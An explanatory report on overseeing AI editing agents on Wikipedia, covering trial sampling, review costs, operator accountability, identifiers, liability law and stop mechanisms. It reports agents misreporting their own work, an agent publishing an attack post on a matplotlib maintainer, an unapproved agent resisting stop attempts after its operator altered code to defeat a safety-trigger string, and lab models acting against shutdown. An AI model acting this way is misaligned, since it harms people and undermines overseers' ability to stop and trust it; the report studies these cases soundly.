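A wiki can use staged release instead of making its whole decision after 50 edits. The agent starts with a little work and gets more as evidence accumulates. Editors would first need to agree on an acceptable error rate, as they do for ClueBot NG.

Whoever runs the trial should set the minimum acceptable results before seeing any, so that nobody adjusts the standard to fit the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, along with more runs where results vary or mistakes would be more serious. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into regular use. They also want testing to continue afterwards, because the conditions around an agent change.

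The link-repair agent from the previous section, with its limit of 200 edits a day, could go through three stages. The numbers are again only examples, and the last column assumes that reviewers find no errors.

| Stage | Edits | Edits that people check | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 50 | All | 5.8% |
| Longer trial | 250 more | All | 1.0% |
| Regular work | Up to 200 a day | 20 a day, chosen at random | 0.1% after 135 days |

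By the end of those 135 days, the agent could have made 27,000 edits, and people would have checked 2,700 of them. Editors would accept some risk during that time in return for useful work. If the vendor replaced the model, the count would have to start again.

If editors had agreed on a limit of 1%, a single error wouldn't have to end the trial. A trial of 473 edits with at most one error would support the same conclusion as 299 edits with none. Reviewers should choose one of these plans in advance, since otherwise they could keep extending the trial until it passed.

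Random checks can also reveal when an agent gets worse. If its error rate suddenly rose to 5%, checking 20 edits a day would give a 64% chance of finding a bad one on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. By then the agent might have made about 30 bad edits, which people could probably repair one by one. If it ran at the usual limit for scripted bots, twenty edits a minute, it would make more than 4,000 bad edits in those three days.

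Small jobs don't need this much planning. If an agent has only 300 links to repair, people can check every edit instead of estimating the error rate. For very large jobs, the time spent checking could be a good reason to refuse an agent. If each check took two minutes, showing an error rate below 0.1% would take volunteers about 100 hours, and a script might do most of the work without that checking.

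Checking a sample of edits is a poor defence against rare, severe failures. If an agent did something seriously harmful once in 10,000 edits, reviewers who checked a tenth of its edits would probably miss it. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI has since begun introducing monitoring that can block an agent's out-of-scope actions as they happen. On a wiki, edit filters and limits on an agent's tools can block some of these actions.

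## Can people check and repair an agent's edits?

Editors can check a bot's work through its account's list of contributions. The list is a complete record of the job because, under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators should not use the account for anything outside the bot's tasks. The approval request gives the purpose of the edits. Edit summaries must be informative, and a script's summaries are usually similar enough to search. Anyone can use a page's history to compare the versions before and after an edit and restore the old one.

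A wiki can require all of this of an agent. It could also require a separate account for each task, a choice the bot policy leaves to the operator, so that link repairs and spelling corrections don't end up in the same list of edits. Editors investigating an undisclosed agent have no such list to start from. A script's mistakes are easy to find because they are similar to one another, but no rule can make an agent's mistakes similar.

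### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Suppose a script and an agent each add saved copies of web pages to 10,000 citations, and each gets 1% of them wrong. The script's 100 bad edits might all come from one fault, such as reading the date 03/04/2015 as 4 March when the article meant 3 April. Once someone finds the cause of one bad edit, a search for dates in that form will find the other 99. The operator, who has to repair the damage, can then correct all 100 with a second script, and the whole job might take an afternoon.

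Some of a script's faults take more judgement to check. Wikipedia's *Bots/Dictionary*, a glossary of bot terms, gives the example of a bot that changes "Dr. Suess" to "Dr. Seuss". The change is usually right, but it would misspell the name of Dr. Hans Eduard Suess. A search can list every page where the bot made the change, but a person must then check which man each page means. If there were 60 such pages and each took three minutes, the checking would take three hours.

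The agent's 100 bad edits might have dozens of causes. One saved copy might come from the wrong year, another might show only a request to accept cookies, and a third might belong to a link that was never dead. A program could search the saved copies for cookie requests, but it would find only that kind of mistake. To be sure of finding all 100, people would have to read all 10,000 edits, which at three minutes each would take 500 hours, or five hours per bad edit.

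Repairing mistakes is easier than finding them if the agent has narrow tools. The link-repair agent can only attach a saved copy to a citation, so a script could remove the bad copies if given a list of them. If an agent had rewritten paragraphs instead, an editor might have to fix each one by hand, especially where other editors had since built on the new text.

Editors could also undo all of the agent's edits without reading them. This would be quick where nobody had since changed the same text, but it would discard 99 good edits for every bad one. It makes more sense when errors are common or when a single error could do serious harm.

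### What a sample finds

Reading a random sample of 500 edits would take 25 hours instead of 500 hours. On average, it would find five of the bad edits and leave the other 95 in the encyclopedia. Finding five errors in 500 edits would also be consistent with a true error rate of about 0.3% to 2.3%, or about 30 to 230 bad edits in the whole batch.

This is precise enough for some decisions. If 100 of the 500 edits were bad, editors would probably undo the whole batch, and if only one was bad, they might leave the rest alone. But a sample is a poor way to find the errors that need repair, unless it shows what several of them have in common.

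Reviewers could instead start with the edits that could do the most harm, such as those to biographies of living people. They would probably prevent more damage per hour this way, but they could no longer use the results to estimate the error rate for the whole job.

### What Wiki Education found in suspected AI text

The 1% error rate is only an assumption, and the rate for article text can be much higher. In January 2026, Wiki Education published its review of the 178 new articles that the AI detector Pangram had flagged. About half its staff had spent a month on the review in the summer of 2025. Only 7% of the articles had fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that a cited source didn't contain the information in the article. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

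Wiki Education didn't review a comparison group of articles that Pangram hadn't flagged, and ordinary Wikipedia articles also contain claims that their sources don't support. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,485 articles about people and estimated that the cited sources didn't support about 27% of the claims checked in the main text. The study used only sources that were publicly accessible online, so some of the missing support may be in books or behind paywalls. A language model made the judgements, although in a test on 160 claims it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

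The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Walden and colleagues counted claims and Wiki Education mostly counted articles. Still, their findings differ widely, from a quarter of the claims in an article to nearly all of them.

Wiki Education studied people who used chatbots, and an agent that opens each source before citing it may do better. The review is more useful as evidence of how hard it is to check edits. Wiki Education says that most of the edits it reverted looked acceptable at first, and that its staff found the problems only when they tried to verify the claims. The cleanup took far longer than it had probably taken the editors to create the articles. Three minutes may therefore be too little time to check an edit when an agent writes prose.

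Wiki Education has since made authors do more of this work. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that staff now remove flagged text and ask whoever added it to quote the passage that supports each claim. The text can return if that person does so. A wiki could ask the same of an agent's operator. This would be harsh for an agent that was wrong 1% of the time, but reasonable for one whose citations usually failed to support its claims.

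### Evidence from a software company

Software developers have more experience than Wikipedia's editors of reviewing AI-written changes in bulk. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company, using 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged (accepted) per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests had the company's label for AI-written work.

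The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, though it should have risen if more mistakes had been getting past overworked reviewers. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. These results count against the view that quality must collapse once AI produces more than people can read.

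Review changed a great deal, however. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues point out that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if review has become more lenient. They think reverts are more informative, but defects that nobody has noticed don't get reverted.

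A flat revert rate would be less reassuring on a wiki than in a codebase, where faulty code may fail a test or break something that a customer complains about. A citation to the wrong source causes no such failure, so it could go unreverted for years.

Studies of other software projects give mixed evidence on how closely people read AI-written changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers received more comments on average than those from people, even though they were merged faster. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests that people and AI produced together in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Both findings could be true if a minority of the changes attracted long discussions.

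### Can another program check the sources?

The software company dealt with its extra work largely by having AI review the code. The nearest equivalent on Wikipedia is a program that compares a claim with its source, such as *AI Source Verification*, a script by the editor Alaexis that uses a language model. The user clicks on a reference, and the script reports whether the source supports the claim fully, partially or not at all. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track their work, one participant suggested testing several models on a small set of examples to see how accurate such checks are.

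In an example from The Signpost, an AI check found that neither of the two citations for a sales figure in the article on the video game Terraria supported it. The article said the game had sold over 64 million copies, but one citation was about sales of a different game and the other was a list of best-selling games. The AI also found an announcement from the game's developer that contained the number.

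Other tools help with related problems. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds claims in need of a citation but doesn't check existing citations. SIDE, an earlier program, suggested better sources. Scientific American reports that 21% of the Wikipedia users who compared its citations with the existing ones preferred SIDE's, 10% preferred the existing ones and 39% had no preference. CLAIRE looks for claims that contradict other claims on Wikipedia. In a study reported by The Signpost, experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with it in the same amount of time. CLAIRE could still miss a false claim that no other article contradicts.

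Source checkers make mistakes too. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a test in which experts reviewed a language model's verdicts on 99 claims, based on evidence from Wikipedia. The model had labelled 33 claims as supported, 33 as refuted and 33 as having insufficient evidence. The experts judged only 24 claims refuted, so at least nine of the model's refutations were wrong. The model often confused evidence that contradicts a claim with evidence that doesn't mention it. This confusion would do little harm on Wikipedia, because the claim fails verification either way. But the experts also judged 37 claims supported, so the model missed at least four of them.

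Even an imperfect checker could save a lot of time. Suppose one flagged 90% of the agent's bad edits and 5% of its good ones. It would flag 585 of the 10,000 edits, 90 of them bad. The table compares this with the other approaches, assuming that people notice every mistake in the edits they read.

| Method | Edits people read | Hours | Bad edits found | Bad edits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
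| Read a random sample | 500 | 25 | about 5 | about 95 |
| Read what the checker flags | 585 | 29 | 90 | 10 |

The checker would do worse than this if it made the same mistakes as the agent. If both used the same language model, they might misread a source in the same way, and the checker would pass the edits that people most needed to see. An operator could reduce this risk by using another company's model for the checker. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the edits that the checker passes, to estimate how many errors it misses.

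### Can an agent explain its own edits?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator could publish this with each edit, which might show reviewers where to look first. But this reasoning, like TomWikiAssist's explanations of its behaviour, may not match what produced the edit. An agent might choose a saved copy because it was first in the list, yet write that it had compared the copy with the article. A reviewer who trusted this would not compare them, even though the agent had not done so.

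An agent's description of what it changed is easier to test, because people can compare it with the change. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found a serious mismatch in 406 of them, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also classified 432 pull requests with partial or serious mismatches, and the most common problem, found in 45%, was a description of changes the agent hadn't made.

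The scoring method found only 55% of the serious mismatches in a validation set of 600 pull requests that people had labelled, and about a quarter of the mismatches it reported were false alarms. But if 1.7% of an agent's edit summaries were misleading, a job of 10,000 edits would include 170 misleading summaries.

The operator can avoid this by having ordinary code write the summaries. In the link-repair example, code already makes the change, so it can also record which citation it changed and the date of the saved copy. The summaries would then be uniform and searchable, like a script's. The software can also log which pages the agent opened. If people found that the agent had made some bad edits without opening the source, they could search the log for every other edit it made that way. Some of the agent's errors would then be as easy to find as a script's.

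The operator could require an agent to provide an exact quotation from the source for each claim it adds, and code could confirm that the quotation appears there. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a draft's author had to link each quantitative claim to an exact quotation. Five of the 15 claims failed. A source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence. This was a single small draft, but its author had read the sources and wasn't in a hurry.

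Somebody would still have to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, and a quotation can mislead if the next sentence in the source qualifies it. But reading a short passage is faster than searching a whole document. If quotations cut each check from three minutes to one, people could check all 10,000 edits in about 167 hours.

### Should an approved agent's edits be hidden?

Wikipedia's bot dictionary gives two meanings for "bot flag". The first is membership of the bot group, which raises some technical limits and lets the account mark its edits as automated. The second is the mark itself, which hides an edit from recent changes by default and lets people hide it from their watchlists. Some approved bots, such as those that notify people about discussions, leave their edits unmarked. A wiki could therefore approve an agent and still keep its edits visible.

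A script that makes 20 edits a minute would flood these lists if its edits were visible, but an agent limited to 200 edits a day would add only about one every seven minutes.

Even when edits are visible, people may not check them properly. Someone looking through recent changes may give each edit a few seconds, and a link to the wrong saved copy looks much like a link to the right one. Watchlists are probably more useful, because people who follow an article often know its subject and may know the source. But some articles have few or no regular watchers, so planned checks are still necessary. The mark makes little difference to these checks, since reviewers can work from the account's list of contributions.

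An agent's edits should probably stay unmarked, and so visible, during its trial and first months of regular work, until the planned checks show an error rate that editors accept. They should become visible again if the operator changes the model. If an agent edits so fast that it floods the lists, it may also be editing too fast for people to check. Under the bot policy, bots doing non-urgent work should already run at a rate that permits review, so the operator should slow the agent down before anyone considers hiding its edits.

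## Who answers for what an agent does?

Publishing logs, slowing an agent down and repairing its mistakes are jobs for the operator, so editors need an operator they can reach. Wikipedia's bot policy treats a bot account as an alternative account of its operator, who stays responsible for its edits even if the operator has set up a page that lets other editors control the bot. Operators must also answer questions on a wiki page. They may add email or a page on a code-hosting site, but these can't replace the wiki page, partly because sending an email can reveal the sender's identity.

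The policy makes operators answerable to other editors, but it doesn't make them legally liable. An operator whose bot damages a thousand articles can lose the bot's approval and eventually the right to edit, but owes nobody money under the policy. The community also tries to keep the law out of its arguments. Wikipedia administrators typically block people who post legal threats against other editors, although two editors in a legal dispute may keep editing if neither makes threats on the site.

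The Bot Approvals Group can add conditions to a task's approval, but complaints about the operator go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures. This causes little trouble with most scripted bots, because their operators are editors with accounts and reputations. The link between operator and bot is closest for administrators. An administrator who loses administrative powers in a dispute should lose them at once on any bots too, and neglecting a bot with these powers counts as misuse of an administrator's tools. An agent's operator may have no other account on the site, in which case editors have nobody to pursue through these procedures.

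### What an operator stands to lose

The rule works best when editors know the operator, and when the operator cares what they think and understands the program well enough to foresee its faults. Adam Shoreland, who ran Addbot, met these conditions. He had made 31 earlier requests under that account, so handling a mistake badly would have put his other bot work at risk, and he could have looked for the fault in his own code. The bot policy favours people like him by asking applicants to be editors in good standing.

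Bryan Jacobs, who ran TomWikiAssist, had less to lose, because the blocked account had been editing for a few weeks at most. Gizmodo reports that he called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to editors' efforts to find out who operated the agent. If the agent's blog is accurate, he learned about the edits the same way the editors did, so he was also badly placed to foresee mistakes.

Foresight may matter less than the other conditions, though. Hagerman didn't expect anyone to object to his bot's signatures, but he replied quickly to the first complaints and changed the bot. An operator who can't predict what an agent will do can still read complaints, switch the agent off and undo its edits. The operator of an unpredictable agent has to do these things more often, and one who finds that too much work can run an agent with a narrower task.

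The agents that the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to OpenAI had never been approved, so editors had no approval to revoke. Even if editors had known whose agents they were, a company that doesn't edit has no reputation among editors to lose. The Foundation used public pressure instead. It wrote that companies that profit from agents "must directly help avoid and repair damage they can do", and that OpenAI, having admitted its agents behave "unpredictably", must accept responsibility for monitoring them.

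A large company at least has a reputation to protect. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the Wikimedia Foundation, because AI developers train their models on Wikipedia's text. But a volunteer who finds one strange sandbox edit still has no operator's talk page where they can ask about it.

### When an agent names its operator

According to The Wikipedian, TomWikiAssist posted its operator's full name on its talk page without being asked. The bot policy requires the operator's account to be identifiable but does not require the operator's real name, so an editor who works under a pseudonym can run a bot under the same pseudonym.

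Wikipedia treats posting another editor's personal information, including their real name, as harassment unless that editor has voluntarily posted it on the site. According to The Signpost's summary, the rule also covers job titles, workplaces and telephone numbers, "whether such information is accurate or not".

It isn't obvious how this applies to an agent. If a bot's edits are its operator's, Jacobs posted his own name and nobody exposed him. This reading fits the rest of the bot policy, since an operator who answers for a bot's articles should also answer for its talk-page messages. But if Jacobs never decided to publish his name, it is hard to call the disclosure voluntary.

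A false name would be worse, because editors who repeated it would be blaming an unapproved bot on somebody who had nothing to do with it. An agent can produce a stranger's name as easily as its operator's. Jacobs later spoke to 404 Media as the operator, so the name was right, but editors couldn't have known that when the name appeared.

One editor tried to verify the operator's identity. According to TomWikiAssist's blog, the agent declined a request for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts and did not answer an email asking "Is this Bryan?" The agent had therefore published a name but withheld the details that might have confirmed it. Editors could have asked only for a short message from the operator's own Wikipedia account, which would have given them someone to talk to without linking the operator to an employer.

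The blog also argues that this arrangement, in which the operator sets a direction and the agent picks the articles, fits no role Wikipedia's policies were written for. But the agent was a bot under the existing policy, so its operator was responsible for what it did.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-hosting site GitHub offered the project a small speed improvement. It was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that he had written up this task to give beginners practice.

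The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. In the post, it complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent had also searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

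At first nobody claimed the agent. According to The Decoder, its operator then came forward anonymously, called the project a "social experiment", and denied having ordered the post or read it before publication. (The operator's statement includes the clause "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a missing "not".) The operator described sending replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

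The operator seems to have known little about the agent's configuration. The agent's instructions described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right. The agent could edit the instruction file, and the operator didn't know when some lines had appeared or changed. The operator had also switched between models from several companies.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. He supports the first explanation with 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them by hand. These are the personal estimates of the man the agent attacked, though he also notes, against his preferred explanation, that the operator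 is unverifiable and that the only logs come from GitHub. 404 Media is more cautious about such agents in general, because much of the apparent AI activity on Moltbook came from people.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to the public how autonomously the agent acted, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. One commenter on his blog objected that people can pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent error if nobody asks who was behind it. The commenter is right about blame, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one. But the operator could have taken the post down whether or not the agent wrote it unprompted, so the duty to repair the damage would be the same.

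The operator explained a good deal in a statement but, by staying anonymous, faced almost no personal consequences. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. By then, about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side, and the news site Ars Technica had published an article about the case with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. Ars Technica withdrew the article, but neither it nor the operator could reach everyone who had already read the false claims.

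### Developer, software maker, operator or platform?

The operator is only one of several parties behind an agent. The table shows who they were in the main cases.

| Party | TomWikiAssist | MJ Rathbun | Agents on Wikimedia sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | Several companies | Probably OpenAI |
| Maker of the agent software | OpenClaw's developers | OpenClaw's developers | Unknown |
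| Operator | Bryan Jacobs | Anonymous | OpenAI, in the Foundation's view |
| Platform | Wikipedia | GitHub | Wikimedia's wikis and other services |

A model's developer can prevent some failures for every operator at once by training the model to refuse. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude decline to write this kind of attack when people ask for it on their websites, which suggests such training is possible. A developer that rents out its model might also notice abuse in the requests it receives. But MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several companies, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing. A developer also can't know every wiki's rules. Writing a short article about a betting site is a normal use of a language model and became a violation only because Wikipedia doesn't allow it.

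The maker of the agent software decides what an agent does by default. OpenClaw's standard instruction file contains an invitation for the agent to rewrite its own personality, along with advice to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking. The maker could have the software hold every public post until the operator approves it. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog, who was developing a competing product, thought the main flaw was that MJ Rathbun's whole safety layer was a text file. A stricter default would probably help careless operators, but it would do less about operators who had told the agent not to ask, since they could turn it off.

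Platforms can remove posts and suspend accounts, and a victim at least knows where to find them. They also keep records that may help identify an operator. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that the public could still see what happened. But a platform usually has no part in launching the agent, and on Wikipedia much of the extra work would fall on volunteers. In its statement on OpenAI, the Foundation objects that AI companies leave smaller organisations to bear the burden of insecure systems.

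The operator chooses the goal, supplies the accounts and can switch the agent off. In the matplotlib case, only the operator knew which companies' models were involved. The operator is therefore best placed to answer first for a particular edit. A developer should bear more of the responsibility when the same fault appears in many operators' agents, because no single operator can fix it. If one company both developed the model and ran the agent, as the Foundation believes OpenAI did, it can't blame a customer.

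Wikipedia divides responsibility when a bot makes edits at other people's request. The bot must publicly disclose which editor asked for each edit, usually in the edit summary, and that editor needs enough skill and knowledge to follow consensus. A wiki could extend this to agents by requiring each summary to name the operator's account and the model version. If the same model version made the same mistake for several operators, editors would have a reason to report it to the model's developer.

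### Can identifiers make operators traceable?

Chan and colleagues propose technical systems for connecting an agent to the people responsible for it. One is identity binding, which verifies a person's or company's identity and links it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry.

The responsible person's identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised people, for instance for a lawsuit, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible. With such confirmation, editors could have learned that a verified person was behind TomWikiAssist without seeing Jacobs's name.

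Identity binding might also expose a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities to gain influence over a network. If one person ran 20 agents that argued for the same change in a discussion, the intermediary could alert editors.

Chan and colleagues also suggest having someone certify claims about an agent, such as what tools it has and how much autonomy its operator allows it. The certifier could later revoke the certificate. An agent ID would identify one instance of an agent and carry information such as its certificates. Identifying the instance matters because two people can run the same model and software with different tools and memories, and one agent may cause trouble while the other doesn't.

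Certificates could help a wiki enforce an approval that names a fixed model version, since a certifier with access to the operator's system might be able to confirm which model the agent uses. A certificate written by the operator without any outside check would be no more reliable than a promise on a user page.

These tools can't do much about an operator who hides. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people can strip identity information from metadata and may be able to remove watermarks. They also note that agent IDs work only if other parties recognise them, and that some services can trace an action only to a pseudonymous user. Wikipedia is one such service, and an agent that doesn't show an ID there looks like a person without one.

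A wiki could try to close this gap by asking every editor to prove they are human. That would end the easy, pseudonymous editing that Wikipedia depends on, and a person could still lend their proof to an agent. For an open wiki, the loss would probably outweigh the benefit of catching agents that have done little damage so far.

Voluntary identifiers would still be useful. TomWikiAssist admitted to being an agent and MJ Rathbun identified itself as one, so people mainly lacked a reliable way to reach the operators. If the large AI companies attached IDs to their agents by default, organisations like the Foundation could attribute the agents' activity with much less effort. An operator would then have to remove the ID deliberately to stay anonymous, and could less easily call the anonymity an oversight.

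### Does the law hold anyone responsible?

Since 1 January 2026, under section 1714.46 of California's *Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in court that the AI autonomously caused the harm. People in California were already responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of AB 316, the bill that added the section. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes the section as a rule for businesses, but the section refers to any such defendant, so it appears to cover someone who runs an agent as a hobby.

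The section removes one defence without making anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how far other people were at fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

If Shambaugh sued MJ Rathbun's operator in California, the operator couldn't escape liability by saying the agent had written the post by itself. But the operator could argue that nobody would have expected the agent's instructions, which a writer quoted by Shambaugh called "very tame", to lead to an attack. Shambaugh could reply that an agent that has been told it is a god and must not stand down is likely to pick a fight. The new section doesn't settle that argument, so an agent's unpredictability could still matter in court.

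Shambaugh would also have to find out whom to sue, and a court order may not be enough to identify them. In 2021 The Signpost described an unenforceable British order that required the Wikimedia Foundation to reveal some editors' identities.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, concerns manufacturers more than users. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity, which might include some agent software.

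Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for such purposes. The Foundation is an organisation, so it couldn't claim for an outage, and volunteers couldn't claim for the hours they spend repairing articles. Someone who merely runs an agent wouldn't normally count as its manufacturer, so national laws on matters such as negligence and defamation would decide whether that person was liable.

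## Can outsiders stop an agent?

A lawsuit is far too slow to stop an agent that is editing now, though it may settle who pays for the damage. If the operator is asleep, unknown or unwilling to stop the agent, someone else has to be able to.

Some stops, such as a page the program checks before editing, work only if the program cooperates. Others work however the program behaves, because the server rejects its edits or requests.

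| Stop | Who can use it | What it needs from the program |
|---|---|---|
| Stop page | Anyone who can edit that page | Code that checks the page and obeys it |
| Exclusion tag | Anyone who can edit the page it protects | Code that looks for the tag |
| Slowing down when servers are busy | The site's engineers, who decide what counts as busy | A setting in each request, and a pause after a refusal |
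| Rate limit | The site's engineers | Nothing |
| Block | Administrators | Nothing |
| Removal of the bot flag | Bureaucrats, the editors who assign the flag | Nothing, though the bot can keep editing |
| Revoked access token | The account holder or the site | Nothing, though the program may have another way to log in |

### Stops that the program has to obey

A bot with a stop page checks that page regularly to determine whether to keep running. For example, it might continue only while the page contains the word "run", so anyone who can edit the page can stop the bot by deleting the word. Wikipedia's bot policy suggests protecting or semi-protecting the page, which restricts who can edit it. This keeps vandals from stopping the bot, but it may also prevent newcomers from stopping it when it malfunctions.

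How quickly an agent stops depends on how often it checks for requests to stop. An agent that makes one edit a minute and checks once an hour could make up to 60 more edits after somebody tells it to stop.

An agent's operator should put the check in the code that saves edits, so that no edit goes through while the page is set to off. If the check is only in the agent's instructions, the model has to fetch the page each time and interpret it, and it might decide that a curt message from one annoyed editor isn't a real order to stop.

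Exclusion tags, such as the "nobots" template, which resulted from the HagermanBot dispute, have the same weakness. Another template, "in use", marks a page that somebody is rewriting. Bots that clean up after people may honour it, but they can ignore it if nobody has edited the page for more than two hours.

Unlike scripts, agents can understand a request that isn't in a template, such as a note asking others to leave a table alone until Friday. But an agent that follows any note it finds may also follow a hostile one.

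Bots can also slow down when Wikipedia's servers are overloaded. Wikimedia keeps copies of its databases on several servers, and heavy editing can make some copies fall behind. A bot can set a maximum lag in each request, normally five seconds. If a copy is further behind than that, the server returns an error and a suggested waiting time, and the bot should wait at least five seconds before trying again. *Maxlag parameter*, a page in the manual for Wikipedia's MediaWiki software, explains that people get priority at busy times, so their edits still go through.

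The server turns away only programs that include the number, but many bots do. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Incorporate appserver saturation into maxlag value in MediaWiki*, engineers later added other signs of strain to the lag figure so that bots would back off for those too. For example, a ten-minute lag in the Wikidata Query Service counts as five seconds of lag.

One drawback is that bots run at full speed until they reach the limit and then all stop. A separate proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would have Wikidata bots slow down gradually instead. According to the proposal, this would be hard to enforce, and bots that ignore the policy could crowd out those that follow it.

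An agent's software can add the number to every request without involving the model. But if the agent can write and run its own code to fetch pages, that code may leave the number out.

### The attempts to halt TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist had no known stop page. An editor instead tried to stop it by posting on its talk page a string of text meant to trigger Claude's safety features.

Accounts differ on whether this worked. The Wikipedian reports that the agent fell silent after the first attempt, and that Chaotic Enby then blocked the account. When the agent returned several days later to answer questions, a second attempt had no effect. The editor checked the public record of changes to the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had altered the code between attempts. Gizmodo says only that the text didn't work, and TomWikiAssist wrote on its blog that the text had no effect on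 its responses.

These accounts may be partly compatible. The agent wrote the post that Gizmodo quotes after the second attempt, when the reported change would already have been in place. But the evidence that the first attempt worked is also thin, because an agent can fall silent for other reasons. TomWikiAssist took a day to answer Chaotic Enby's later question, so it may not have been checking its talk page continuously. The operator's code change suggests that the first attempt had an effect, although the change could have been a precaution.

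Text like this is a poor way to stop agents, even if it worked once. It was aimed at one company's models, so an editor would have to know or guess which model an agent used. The operator could also change the software, as TomWikiAssist's operator reportedly did. And if the text worked reliably, a vandal could put it in an article to disable every approved agent that read the page.

The agent complained that the attempt to stop it was "targeted interference" with its ability to take part in a discussion. This is unconvincing as a claim of harassment. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, editors should try a bot's stop button before asking for a block, and they could reasonably look for a substitute when there wasn't one. But operators provide and explain stop buttons themselves. Text that exploits a model's safety features is closer to the prompt injection that operators try to defend against, so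 a responsible operator might block such text without meaning to escape control.

In laboratory tests, some language models have sometimes acted to prevent their own shutdown, which is another reason not to let the model decide whether to obey an order to stop.

### Stops that the server enforces

The server checks for a block whenever an account tries to save an edit, so the block on TomWikiAssist didn't depend on Claude or the agent's software.

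Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators can block an account, a network address or a range of addresses, with or without an end date. They don't have to give a warning first. They can also remove a blocked account's access to its own talk page, as one did with TomWikiAssist, but the policy reserves this for continued abuse, or for serious threats, accusations or attempts to expose somebody's identity. Appeals must then go through a separate ticket system.

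Administrators also have to decide whether to block more than the account. A soft block affects only the account. A hard block also bars the network address the account last used and any other address from which it then tries to edit, and it stops the account from creating new ones. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, administrators should soft-block suspected bots, because the operator or other bots may be using the same address.

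A soft block makes sense for a script whose operator will fix it or apply for approval. It is riskier for an agent, because whoever controls the account can register another one, and a general-purpose agent may be able to do this itself. The blocking policy recommends a hard block for disruptive or malicious accounts, so administrators could use one when an agent has ignored warnings or seems likely to return.

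A block also doesn't stop an agent from reading Wikipedia, so blocking accounts would have done little about the millions of pages that the Wikimedia Foundation believes OpenAI's agents crawled. A wiki block wouldn't have kept the agents off Etherpad either, which is a separate service.

Rate limits can reduce this kind of traffic. The server counts the requests from each account or address over a set period and refuses any above the limit. The server doesn't have to know what is sending the requests, but an agent can stay below the limit by working slowly or by spreading its requests across accounts or addresses. If a site allowed ten requests a minute from each address, an operator with 50 addresses could make 500 a minute.

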